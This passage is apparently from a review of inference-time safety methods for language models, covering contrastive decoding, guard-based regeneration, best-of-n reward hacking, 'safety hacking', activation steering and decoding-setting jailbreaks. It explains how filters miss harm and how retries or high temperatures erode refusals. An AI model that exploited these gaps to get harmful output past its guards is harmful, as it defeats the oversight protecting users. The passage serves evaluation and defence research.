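Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, show how badly contrastive decoding can go wrong. In a pilot study, they took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and subtracted α times the logits of an uncensored version with an unsafe system prompt. As α rose from 0 to 1, measured harm on the BeaverTails prompts fell from 12.28 to 6.55 per cent. Over the same range, the quality of replies that had been safe to begin with fell from 64.5 to almost zero. (Quality here is a win rate against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.)

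The formula Hu and colleagues used, z − αz′, may explain the loss of usable text, because it has no term to restore what the subtraction removes. On a harmless question the two models will often agree, and the result is then (1 − α)z, which is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/(1 − α). That temperature is 2 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 0.75, and at α = 1 all tokens become equally likely. In DExperts and in Bach and colleagues' version, agreement between the models leaves the original logits unchanged. At the strongest setting, Hu and colleagues' model had mostly stopped producing usable text, but someone who looked only at the harm score would have concluded that it had become almost twice as safe.

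CARE, the remedy Hu and colleagues propose, intervenes only when a guard model flags the reply. The system withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user while the guard checks the reply every 20 tokens. After a flag, the system deletes the withheld tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and generates a replacement, up to five times. If all five fail, it continues anyway. The replacement can come from sampling again, from contrastive decoding, or from what Hu and colleagues call introspection, where the model writes a short self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" and continues from there.

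| Method | Measured harm | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token, α = 1 | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| CARE with fresh draws | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| CARE with contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| CARE with introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 |

The quality scores show that CARE didn't break most replies or refuse everything. But they are averages over all prompts, and the guard left most replies unchanged, so they don't show that the rewritten ones were good. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help finding out where a girl lives. The model apologises three times and keeps making much the same suggestions, including her social media and mutual friends.

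Harmful replies that the judge misses are the harder problem, because the HarmBench classifier was both the guard inside the loop and the judge that produced the harm scores. If a system redrew every flagged reply until the guard passed it, measured harm would be zero however many harmful replies the guard had missed. In the earlier invented example, 4.3 per cent of the final replies would still be harmful. If the classifier's sensitivity were 0.40 instead of 0.90, that share would be 21 per cent, and measured harm would still be zero.

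Some of Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this effect explains only part of the drop. Fresh draws, which pass through the same guard, lowered measured harm by about 2 percentage points from the original 12.28 per cent, while introspection lowered it by nearly 8. The apology doesn't seem to explain the classifier's lower harm scores either, since a version that opened with "...wait" scored 4.44 per cent. Another variant stopped consulting the guard after the first flag and used contrastive decoding for the rest of the reply. It had the lowest harm score of the variants at α = 1, 3.54 per cent, even without further selection by the guard. But its quality score was also lower, at 45.41, and the pilot study shows that long stretches of such decoding can degrade text.

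CARE very probably does reduce harm, since it removes passages that a reasonably good classifier flags and usually replaces them with something milder. The size of the reduction is uncertain because no human reader or independent judge checked the harm scores. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as safe as its guard. They also found that holding back more text lowered measured harm to about 1 per cent, but made waits longer and replies somewhat worse.

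### Filtering tokens by their predicted outcome

CARE removes harmful text after it appears. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is meant to prevent harmful text while leaving safe replies unchanged. The method estimates the value V of each partial reply, the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the model continues as usual. The sampler rejects any token that would bring V below a threshold c and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

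Suppose that three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values V of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90. With c = 0.5, the filter removes the second token and rescales the others to 0.71 and 0.29. A common alternative multiplies each probability by exp(λV) and rescales the results. With λ = 2, this gives 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the model can still choose the risky second token. The alternative also shifts probabilities when every token is safe, while the filter leaves them unchanged.

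Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often the filter disturbs replies that would have been safe anyway. Among those replies, the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, behave like a fair bet, in that their expected next value equals their current one. A fair bet that can't go below zero multiplies its starting value by L or more with probability at most 1/L. If s is the chance that an unfiltered reply to a prompt ends safely, the odds start at (1 − s)/s, and they must exceed (1 − c)/c before the filter acts. The chance of that is therefore at most

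c/(1 − c) × (1 − s)/s

For s = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the filter alters at most 11 per cent of safe replies. Lowering c to 0.2 reduces this maximum to 2.8 per cent, but also lets riskier text through.

The proof assumes that V is exactly right. In practice, Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to estimate V from the model's internal state. They then use a separate set of safe replies to choose a threshold that should keep the rate of needless interventions near a chosen target, and in their tests the rate did stay near it. The filtered replies were also closer in meaning to the originals than replies from three competing methods, and were about as helpful or more so.

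How many outputs remain unchanged depends on that target, and some of the best safety figures come from generous ones.

| Prompts | Needless interventions allowed | Harmless replies, unfiltered | Harmless replies, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 92.5% |

An intervention may replace only one token, so the 85 per cent figure doesn't mean that most safe replies were ruined. The similarity and helpfulness scores, and ratings from a separate reward model, suggest that broken text and blanket refusal are unlikely explanations for the drop in measured harm. But at these settings the filter could alter around half or more of the safe replies.

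The evaluation doesn't rule out that the judge missed harmful replies, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the replies used to train the network on what counts as safe and judged the final results. The proof that filtering can only improve expected safety is limited in the same way, since "safe" in these experiments means rated safe by this judge. If the judge tends to miss politely worded fraud, the network will learn to give such text a high value, and the filter will let it through.

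To test the method's robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the value estimates. Even when the noise was twice as large as the estimates' own variation, 87.5 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF replies counted as harmless, against 76 per cent without any filter. They take this as evidence that the method tolerates errors, which may be right, since a weak signal can add up over hundreds of tokens. But a filter that rejects tokens partly at random also disturbs the text, which might itself make the judge more lenient. The published table gives no quality scores for the noisy runs, so readers can't use it to separate the two explanations.

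## Choosing among outputs by their safety score

The methods above change the probabilities of individual tokens. Another approach leaves them unchanged and chooses among finished replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual version, best-of-n selection. The system generates n replies to the same prompt, scores each one with a reward model (a network that predicts how good a reply is), and returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer can also be a harm judge, in which case the system returns the reply with the lowest harm score.

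A reply can get the top score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Suppose that each score is the reply's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 20 replies will then score about 2.6 above average, but its expected quality will be only about 1.3 above average, with error making up the rest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. If some errors are much larger than any real difference in quality, the top-scoring reply among many will usually be one that the scorer greatly overrates.

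### How a filter's misses add up

The same thing happens with a filter that only passes or rejects answers. Suppose a filter misses 5 per cent of harmful answers, and a model gives only harmful answers to a certain prompt. A single draw passes the filter with probability 0.05. If misses are independent, at least one of 20 draws passes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64, and at least one of 100 draws passes with probability 0.994.

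A system that returns any answer that passes, and declines only when none does, would therefore give a harmful answer to this prompt 64 per cent of the time. The calculation is the same as for an attacker who retries the prompt, except that the system does the retrying and the user asks only once.

Independence is a strong assumption, because 20 answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, and a filter that misses one may well miss the rest. In the table, the average miss rate stays at 5 per cent, but the distribution of misses across prompts varies.

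| Where the filter misses | Chance that a harmful answer passes, 1 draw | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of answers on every prompt | 5% | 64% |
| 10% on half of the prompts, none on the rest | 5% | 44% |
| 50% on a tenth of the prompts, none on the rest | 5% | 10% |
| Every answer on 5% of the prompts, none on the rest | 5% | 5% |

Correlated misses make extra draws less dangerous on average, but they concentrate the danger in certain prompts. In the last row, one prompt in twenty gets no protection, and anyone who finds such a prompt can reuse it. Misses probably cluster to some extent. For example, some guard models miss more harm in stories, so asking for a story may raise the miss rate for all 20 draws.

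### When more selection makes things worse

Khalaf and colleagues study how the quality of the chosen reply changes as n grows. They distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score used for selection, from the true reward, which is what the operator actually wants. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the model's replies, so that the scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n then picks a reply at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which moves towards 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, the average true reward is

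f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

Suppose the score is right for 95 per cent of replies, where r(u) = u, but the 5 per cent with the highest scores are worthless. The integral is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| n | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

True reward peaks at n = 4 and then collapses, while the average proxy score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues call this inference-time reward hacking, and they call the peak the hacking threshold.

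Their theorem allows four patterns as n increases, although they call hacking inevitable. True reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem assumes that true reward is bounded and never negative, and that a higher n shifts selection smoothly towards higher scores, as in best-of-n.

The theorem as stated in the main text covers every such reward, which seems too broad. For example, r(u) could be 1 below the median, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 again up to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. The average reward would then be 0.51 at n = 1, 0.10 at n = 10, 0.94 at n = 500 and 0.01 at n = 50,000, so it would fall, rise and fall again. For best-of-n, the average does rise and then fall if the true reward has a single peak as the score increases and drops low enough at the very top, as in the simpler example.

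Their remedy is hedging, which means relying only partly on the score. One way is to stop increasing n when true reward peaks. Another is soft best-of-n, which draws n replies and picks each with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every reply is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. An algorithm called HedgeTune finds the best n or λ by locating the point where a small increase no longer changes the average true reward.

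In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the highest scores. With the top 5 per cent wrong, hedging raised true reward by about 10 per cent over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on preferences from an established one, AlpacaRM, which they treated as the true reward. With some of these small models as the proxy, true reward showed the same rise and fall, and hedging recovered the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0.

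Neither test measured harm. HedgeTune also needs true scores for a sample of replies, so hedging a safety score would require harm labels for that sample that are more trustworthy than the score itself. Any harm those labels missed would distort the setting too. *Whether or Where?* (2026) builds on this work with a rule that uses an audited sample to set how many draws to allow.

### Penalising unfamiliar replies

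Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to correct the score itself. They argue that a reward model is reliable on typical replies and that a large n turns up unusual ones that it overrates. Their method, caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary replies from the language model. The small network predicts badly on replies unlike its training data, so the system subtracts its prediction error from the score:

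adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)

They tested caution on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with maths and reasoning problems, where a right answer counts as true reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | With caution, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
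| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The small network was trained only on GSM8K, so the gains on the other two tasks are decent evidence that the method generalises. On those tasks the penalty worked better without the reward model, whose preferences evidently made the choices worse overall. In one case, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000 that was long and detailed but ignored the required format, and caution moved it to 996th.

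Yu and colleagues expect similar results on safety tasks but did not test any. The penalty might well work against loops and nonsense, which don't look like ordinary replies. Its effect on harmful answers would depend on the training replies. If many of those are harmful, harmful answers will look familiar and the penalty won't count against them.

### Safety hacking

Many systems use a filter to remove replies that look unsafe and a reward model to pick the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, August 2026) studies this arrangement and defines safety hacking as returning a reply that passes the learned safety filter but violates the true standard of safety.

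They separate two causes. Contamination is the share of harmful answers among those that pass, and amplification is whatever the ranking adds to it. In the earlier invented example, the judge passed 695 of 1,000 answers, of which 30 were harmful. A system that returned a random passed answer would return a harmful one 4.3 per cent of the time, however many answers it drew. If the reward model instead ranks those 30 harmful answers above all the safe ones, the system returns a harmful answer whenever it draws at least one of them. With 20 draws, the probability of that is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 per cent.

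Wachi and colleagues prove that a less extreme ranking can also lead to safety hacking. If very high rewards are more common among harmful replies that pass the filter than among safe ones, by a margin that keeps growing at higher rewards, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as n increases. This holds even if the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors.

In Wachi and colleagues' toy problem, 39 per cent of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1 per cent are harmful and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The safe replies have a true reward of 0.8 and the harmful ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors are five times as large on the harmful ones. The rate of safety hacking was 2.3 per cent with one draw and 99.96 per cent with 8,192. When they made the errors equally large on both groups, the rate fell to zero by 32 draws. Drawing many replies is therefore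 dangerous only when the reward model overrates the harmful ones.

The experiment with real models used 714 harmful test prompts, with 256 replies to each sampled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the replies, and one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork, ranked those that passed. The HarmBench classifier stood in for the true standard. The rates below exclude cases where no reply passed the filter.

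| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Safety hacking, n = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Safety hacking, n = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Part with no safe reply to choose, n = 256 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Part where a harmful reply outranked the safe ones, n = 256 | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The replies, filter decisions and harm labels were the same in both columns, so only the ranking can explain the difference. With Beaver, the reward the system was maximising rose with n, while GPT-5-mini's ratings of safe helpfulness fell. With Skywork, more draws made the output safer by the classifier's standard, so an operator can't assume either outcome.

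Replacing the filter with ShieldGemma while keeping Beaver gave a smaller rise in harmful replies, from 12.1 per cent at n = 1 to 14.8 per cent at n = 256, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. These rates exclude cases where no reply passed the filter, which were 14 per cent of the total at n = 1 and 1 per cent at n = 256. If those cases count as safe refusals, the rate rises from about 10.4 to 14.6 per cent, because extra draws replaced many of the refusals with answers, some of them harmful.

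In these figures, a reply counts as safety hacking if the filter passed it but the HarmBench classifier flagged it. Some of these cases may be false alarms, and harmful replies that both the filter and the classifier missed don't count. Wachi and colleagues say they do not treat the classifier as ground truth.

Their remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, limits how strongly the ranking can favour any one reply. It clips the rewards to a fixed range of width R and gives each passed reply the weight

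max(0, (reward − λ)/β)

with λ set so that the weights average 1. It then picks a reply at random in proportion to the weights. A larger β makes the choice more even. If κ is the share of harmful replies among those that pass, the chance of safety hacking is at most

κ + √((R/β) · κ(1 − κ))

for any n. In the toy problem κ is 0.025, R is 4 and β is 1, so the limit is 34 per cent. That is a loose guarantee, but the actual rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent.

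The method can't remove harmful replies that the filter has already passed, and it isn't always safer than taking the top-ranked reply. With the Skywork reward model at n = 256, its rate of safety hacking was 8.7 per cent, against 6.8 per cent for taking the top-ranked reply. Skywork tended to rank safe replies higher, so the method did worse by weakening its influence. Before choosing between the two, an operator would need to know whether the reward model tends to favour safe or harmful replies, and finding out requires harm labels from a source other than the filter.

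### Separating selection from evaluation

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, looked for ways to stop models from helping users build a bomb. They avoided automated grading because a defence that used the same grader as a filter would score perfectly by construction. CARE has a less extreme form of this problem, because its guard also judged its results.

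The researchers judged the replies themselves, with at least two agreeing on borderline cases. To save time, they sometimes read only a sample, leaving out replies with very many words like "shrapnel" because these might be repetitive. The sample could miss repetitive but usable instructions, and they describe the resulting success rates as lower bounds.

A different automated judge is better than the same one, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In the invented example, 4.3 per cent of passed answers are harmful, and the first judge missed all of them. Suppose a second judge also catches 90 per cent of harmful answers overall. If its misses are unrelated to the first judge's, it flags 90 per cent of these answers, so the measured harm rate is 3.9 per cent, not counting false alarms. If it misses half of them, the measured rate is only 2.2 per cent. Two guard models trained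 on similar data could easily share that many misses.

Some researchers do keep the roles separate. Wachi and colleagues used different models to filter, rank and evaluate outputs. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns training rather than selection, ran its judge, a large model, only at evaluation time, so the judge's scores never influenced training.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, did not separate them in their main results. Their method adjusts the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model) but not the model's weights. At each step it makes small random changes to the embeddings, generates a reply to each version, and scores the replies with OpenAI's Moderation API. It then moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the score. It stops after ten steps, or earlier if the highest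 of the API's 13 harm scores falls below 0.1.

Llama 3.1 8B originally gave flagged replies to 218 of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, and with the method it gave none. Four of the five models tested ended with no flagged replies on any set of prompts, while the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, still had 59 on the adversarial set, down from 278. But the only safety results in the main text come from the same API that the method uses to choose replies. For the four models with no flagged replies, the highest remaining score on every set of prompts is between 0.096 and 0.100, almost exactly the score at which the method stops searching.

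These results show that a small change to the embeddings is usually enough to find a reply that the API scores as safe. This was not guaranteed, since the search often failed for Gemma. It is unknown how many of the new replies are harmless. The API received only the first 128 tokens of each reply, so its scores don't reflect harm that began later. Saglam and Kalogerias also note that the API gives high harm scores to refusals that repeat the harmful request. Part of the fall in scores may come from refusals that no longer quote the request, which would make the score more accurate without making the model safer.

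The comparison with other defences has the same problem. With three other methods, Llama 3.1 8B gave between 85 and 199 flagged replies to the adversarial prompts, but none of those methods used the API's scores to choose outputs.

Saglam and Kalogerias also tried 210 harmless prompts with adversarial wording and found that harm scores did not rise. This result doesn't show that the answers stayed useful, because repetitive text or a needless refusal would also score low. The stopping rule is better evidence of usefulness, since the method leaves a reply unchanged if it already scores below 0.1, as most replies to harmless prompts should. To check whether the replies that did change stayed useful, a judge not used in the search would have to compare them with the originals.

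## Changes to internal activations and sampling settings

Saglam and Kalogerias altered the vectors that enter the model. Activation steering makes a similar change further inside, with no search at run time. Between one layer and the next, each token has a vector called its activation, written h. Steering adds a second vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers usually build v by running the model on text that shows a behaviour and on text that shows its opposite, averaging the activations for each, and subtracting the opposite's average from the behaviour's. A positive α should then produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less.

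### Why strong steering breaks text

The activation carries the information that later layers use about the request and the reply so far. Most current models also rescale each activation to a standard size before the next layer uses it, so adding a large vector shrinks the original activation's share of the result. In an invented example, h has length 10, v has length 4, and the two are at right angles. The added vector then makes up 14 per cent of the squared length of the result at α = 1, half at α = 2.5, and 80 per cent at α = 5. At that point the later layers receive nearly the same input for every token, whatever the user asked.

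A moderate push can therefore produce the wanted behaviour, while a strong one destroys the information the model needs to write a sentence. If v makes a model more harmful, measured harm may rise with strength, peak, and then fall as the text breaks down. If v is meant to reduce harm, measured harm falls as refusals become more common and may keep falling as the text breaks down, so the curve can look like steady progress.

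Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, recorded a curve of the first kind. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and defined v as the average difference between the copy's activations and the original's on the same prompts. They then added v at the first 16 layers of the original model and sent it 313 harmful requests.

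GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for harm, and for coherence on a scale of 0 to 100. The harm rate was the percentage of all 313 answers, including incoherent ones, that were harmful and scored above 50 for coherence. It was 0.32 per cent at strength 1, 8.63 per cent at 2, 37.38 per cent at 2.5, 12.78 per cent at 3, and zero at 5.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Harmful and coherent answers | Share of all 313 | Share of coherent answers |
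|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The scores at strengths 1 and 5 are almost the same, but the model wrote readable answers to every request at strength 1 and only four readable answers at strength 5. The model also did not become safe again when the score fell between strengths 2.5 and 3, since most of the answers that still made sense at strength 3 were harmful. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the decline as recovered safe behaviour.

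They also tried a vector built the same way from secure code, at strength 3 in four middle layers. With this vector, the model gave no harmful answers to the 313 requests. All its answers were coherent, so incoherent output can't explain the lack of harmful ones.

The coherence threshold might exclude usable instructions buried in rambling text, because the scoring guide gives a confused or rambling answer about 50. The measure therefore probably understates harm at strengths where text is only starting to break down. The paper also gives both 23.32 and 33.55 per cent for what appears to be the same setting (strength 3, the same four middle layers and the same requests), so small differences between settings may mean little.

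### The same strength in different models

A steering strength that is mild for one model can make another break down. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) steered four open models towards or away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They scaled each steering vector to length 1 before applying the strength. Mistral 7B broke down at strength 6 in either direction and Llama 3.1 8B at 20, but at 28 the Qwen and Phi models still gave results the researchers were willing to use.

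Mistral broke down when pushed either towards sycophancy or away from it, which suggests that the size of the push mattered more than its direction. Mistral's activations may typically be smaller than those of some other models, so that a push of length 6 disturbs it more, but this is an inference.

Sharma and colleagues set each model's usable range of strengths by checking whether its text was still healthy, without looking at the sycophancy scores, and excluded settings where the model had crashed. A researcher who chose the strength with the best sycophancy score might have picked one of those settings. The same precaution would make sense for harm, which this study did not measure.

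### Garbled answers behind a perfect score

Some defences train a model so that harmful requests produce different activations. They change the weights, so they aren't inference-time changes, but they can break text in the same way. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this with the benign garble rate, which is how often a model replies to harmless requests with gibberish, and tests it on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

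The table compares the paper's own method, AnchorRep, with circuit breakers, a defence from Zou and colleagues that is designed to produce broken text. The attacks are 1,900 prompts optimised to break other models.

| Model and defence | Successful attacks | Benign garble rate | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 0% | 77.1% | −48.6 points |
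| Llama-3-8B, AnchorRep | 1.1% | 0% | −7.7 points |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 1.0% | 22.1% | −2.4 points |
| Mistral-7B, AnchorRep | 1.0% | 0% | +4.1 points |

On Llama-3, circuit breakers appear to stop every attack and make the model far less likely to refuse harmless requests. The drop in refusals is probably an illusion, because a garbled reply contains no refusal. The MT-Bench conversation score fell by only 0.18, presumably because few of its questions sound dangerous. None of the usual three measures (attack success, needless refusals and conversation quality) would have revealed the garbled replies.

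The model with circuit breakers also produced gibberish for about three quarters of harmless requests that used alarming words, which weakens the earlier case for counting circuit breakers as a safety gain.

AnchorRep trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts differ from those of a second, unchanged model. The results depend on the layer at which the training is applied. A quarter of the way through the network, it left Mistral with a garble rate of 12.2 per cent. At five eighths of the depth, the text stayed intact, but up to 20 per cent of attacks on Llama-3 succeeded. Only the halfway point kept both garbling and attack success low on all five models tested.

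AnchorRep's reported attack success rates may be slightly too low. Wertheizer and colleagues read the replies that automated judges had flagged as successful attacks and overturned the flag when a reply contained nothing usable. Many of these replies were fluent but empty, including one about a fictional device called the "Cerebro-Reader 3000". This correction is right if the standard is real assistance, but checking only flagged replies can lower the success rate and cannot raise it.

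### Steering only where it is needed

The formula above shifts every token's activation by the same amount, even if the activation already points the right way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that steer selectively. Both calculate how far a token's activation lies along a direction such as honesty and compare this number, ρ, with a boundary m learned by a simple classifier. They leave the activation unchanged if ρ is above m. If ρ is below m, one method moves the activation to a fixed target, and the other adds 2α(m − ρ) along the direction, which at α = 1 reflects the activation across the boundary.

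Suppose m is 0 and three tokens have values of −3, −0.2 and 2. The reflecting method turns these into 3, 0.2 and 2, so it changes the first a lot, the second slightly and the third not at all. Fixed steering with a push of 5 adds 5 to each value, giving 2, 4.8 and 7. This is most excessive for the third token, which needed no change.

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a system prompt telling it to conceal its own failures, then used three methods to steer it back towards honesty. At the best layers, all three raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence at about 87 to 89. The coherence scores are similar partly because the researchers looked for the strongest effect among settings that kept at least 90 per cent of a normally prompted model's coherence.

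The methods differed more on outcomes that the selection rule didn't cover. In conversations of several turns, fixed steering led to much more repetition within and between replies. It also did the most damage to general ability. Herbster and colleagues measured honesty and compassion, so it is unclear whether selective steering would preserve text quality equally well when the aim is to reduce harmful answers. They point out that one earlier evaluation of steering used 17 safety datasets without checking whether the text was coherent.

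Selective methods still have side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures of the intended effect, fluency, general ability, safety and robustness. The targets were 500 concepts, most of them unrelated to harm. Increasing a method's strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Any activation-steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall.

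One of their scores handles broken text well. It is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for the target concept, relevance and fluency, and is zero if any rating is zero. A reply rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 1.33.

Yang and colleagues' safety measure is less protected because it counts any fall in attack success as an improvement. If strong steering makes the text incoherent and the judge rates it as safe, their suite would show better safety and worse fluency, so a reader would have to check both.

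The problem also occurs outside safety research. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) steered a small Llama model between calm and stormy prose for an art installation based on a Joseph Conrad novella. They needed a separate coherence rating to choose their settings because the classifier that rated storminess could give nonsense the highest scores.

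### Temperature and refusals

Sampling settings act later, on the logits, and don't change the activations for a given text. Two studies of temperature seem to disagree about its effect on safety.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and five random seeds at each. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Measured by full compliance, harm was lowest at temperature 1.0, the highest tested, where 3.0 per cent of replies complied fully.

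Larsen suggests that replies at this temperature may have failed to engage with the request because they were less coherent. That is possible but untested, and sampling at temperature 1.0 uses the model's own distribution, which usually produces readable text in chat models. Some replies may instead have moved from full to partial compliance, which would lower this score without making them refusals.

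The average also doesn't show that labels became less consistent at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1 per cent at temperature 0 to 23.6 per cent at 1.0. Labels can change even at temperature 0 because of small numerical differences between runs and inconsistent judging. The changes were concentrated in unclear cases. About 89 per cent of requests for copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's definition, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

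In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that higher temperatures weaken refusals. They took the prompts that each of seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new replies at temperature 2.0. On average, 91.9 per cent of the new replies were still coherent refusals, but between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts.

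If every prompt lost its refusal at the average rate and each draw were independent, about 57 per cent of prompts would lose it at least once in ten draws. The observed figures are well below that, either because the failures cluster on certain prompts, as in Larsen's results, or because some of the lost refusals were incoherent text, which the stricter count of coherent non-refusals excludes.

The two studies can be reconciled. Howard and colleagues began with prompts that the model had refused. Prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding may become refusals at a higher temperature, as in the toy example where "Sorry" became more common, but the 91.9 per cent excludes them. Larsen's average includes changes in both directions. A higher temperature could therefore undo existing refusals while average compliance stays level or falls.

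Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding as a remedy. The system first decodes greedily and compares the opening, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the text matches none of them, the system discards it and samples a new reply at the high temperature. If the text still matches at the end, the system returns the greedy refusal. The check usually ends after a few tokens, so it adds only 2.2 to 4.3 per cent to the median waiting time for prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

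The method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 per cent. At least 98.1 per cent of the prompts that the models answered under greedy decoding still went to ordinary high-temperature sampling. The decision whether to sample this way depends only on the prompt, so sampling again can't undo a refusal. This partly answers the objection that another draw may bring back a harmful answer.

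But the gate preserves whatever the model does under greedy decoding, including its mistakes. Needless refusals of harmless prompts remain, and the gate gives no protection when the model answers a harmful request under greedy decoding. The reported gain is in refusals, so it is weaker evidence about measured harm on other prompts.

Howard and colleagues used newer truncation rules that adapt to the model's confidence and keep text readable at temperatures that would previously have made it incoherent. Because these rules also keep harmful replies readable, a study that adds truncation at a high temperature could report more harm simply because more of the answers make sense.

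### The best of 392 replies

Some apparent effects of decoding settings come from how researchers count successful attacks. Huang and colleagues' Generation Exploitation attack varies the decoding settings and leaves the prompt unchanged. For each prompt, they drew eight replies under each of 49 configurations, 392 in total. They used a scoring model to choose the most harmful-looking reply and counted the prompt as broken if a judge flagged that reply. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate was 0.89, compared with 0.31 for a well-known attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt.

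As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rival method's score came from a single reply per prompt. The comparison was therefore between the best of 392 attempts and a single attempt. The rival method's search produces 500 candidate strings for each prompt, so a fairer test would have used the best result from 392 of them.

One experiment measured how much the settings themselves mattered by drawing 49 replies per prompt from Llama 2 models under each of the 49 configurations, using the same 100 harmful prompts. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 in nearly all configurations, except at the highest temperatures. The success rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature and with looser truncation.

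Higher temperature spread the risk over more prompts. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with 20 of 100 prompts and never with the others. The success rate is then 0.20 whether each prompt is tried once or 49 times. At a higher temperature the model might always comply with 12 prompts, comply one time in ten with another 80, and never comply with the last 8. The rate for a single reply is still 0.20, but with 49 attempts per prompt the model complies at least once with nearly all of the 80, and the rate rises to 0.92.

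The rate for the best of 49 fairly measures the danger from an attacker who can retry, but it doesn't show that the average reply became more harmful. A defence could also look more effective than it is if researchers tested the defended model with one greedy reply and the undefended model with the best of many samples.

Broken text can also inflate such scores. Huang and colleagues noticed that their judge flagged replies containing only special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, so they filtered those replies out. With 392 attempts per prompt, one empty reply misclassified as a jailbreak could be enough to count the prompt as jailbroken.

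### The length limit

The maximum length of a reply, which evaluators often treat as a technical detail, can affect the measured attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues, who created the HarmBench benchmark in 2024, found that this rate fell as the tested model generated more tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues cite this result and think it plausible that judges make different errors on replies of different lengths.

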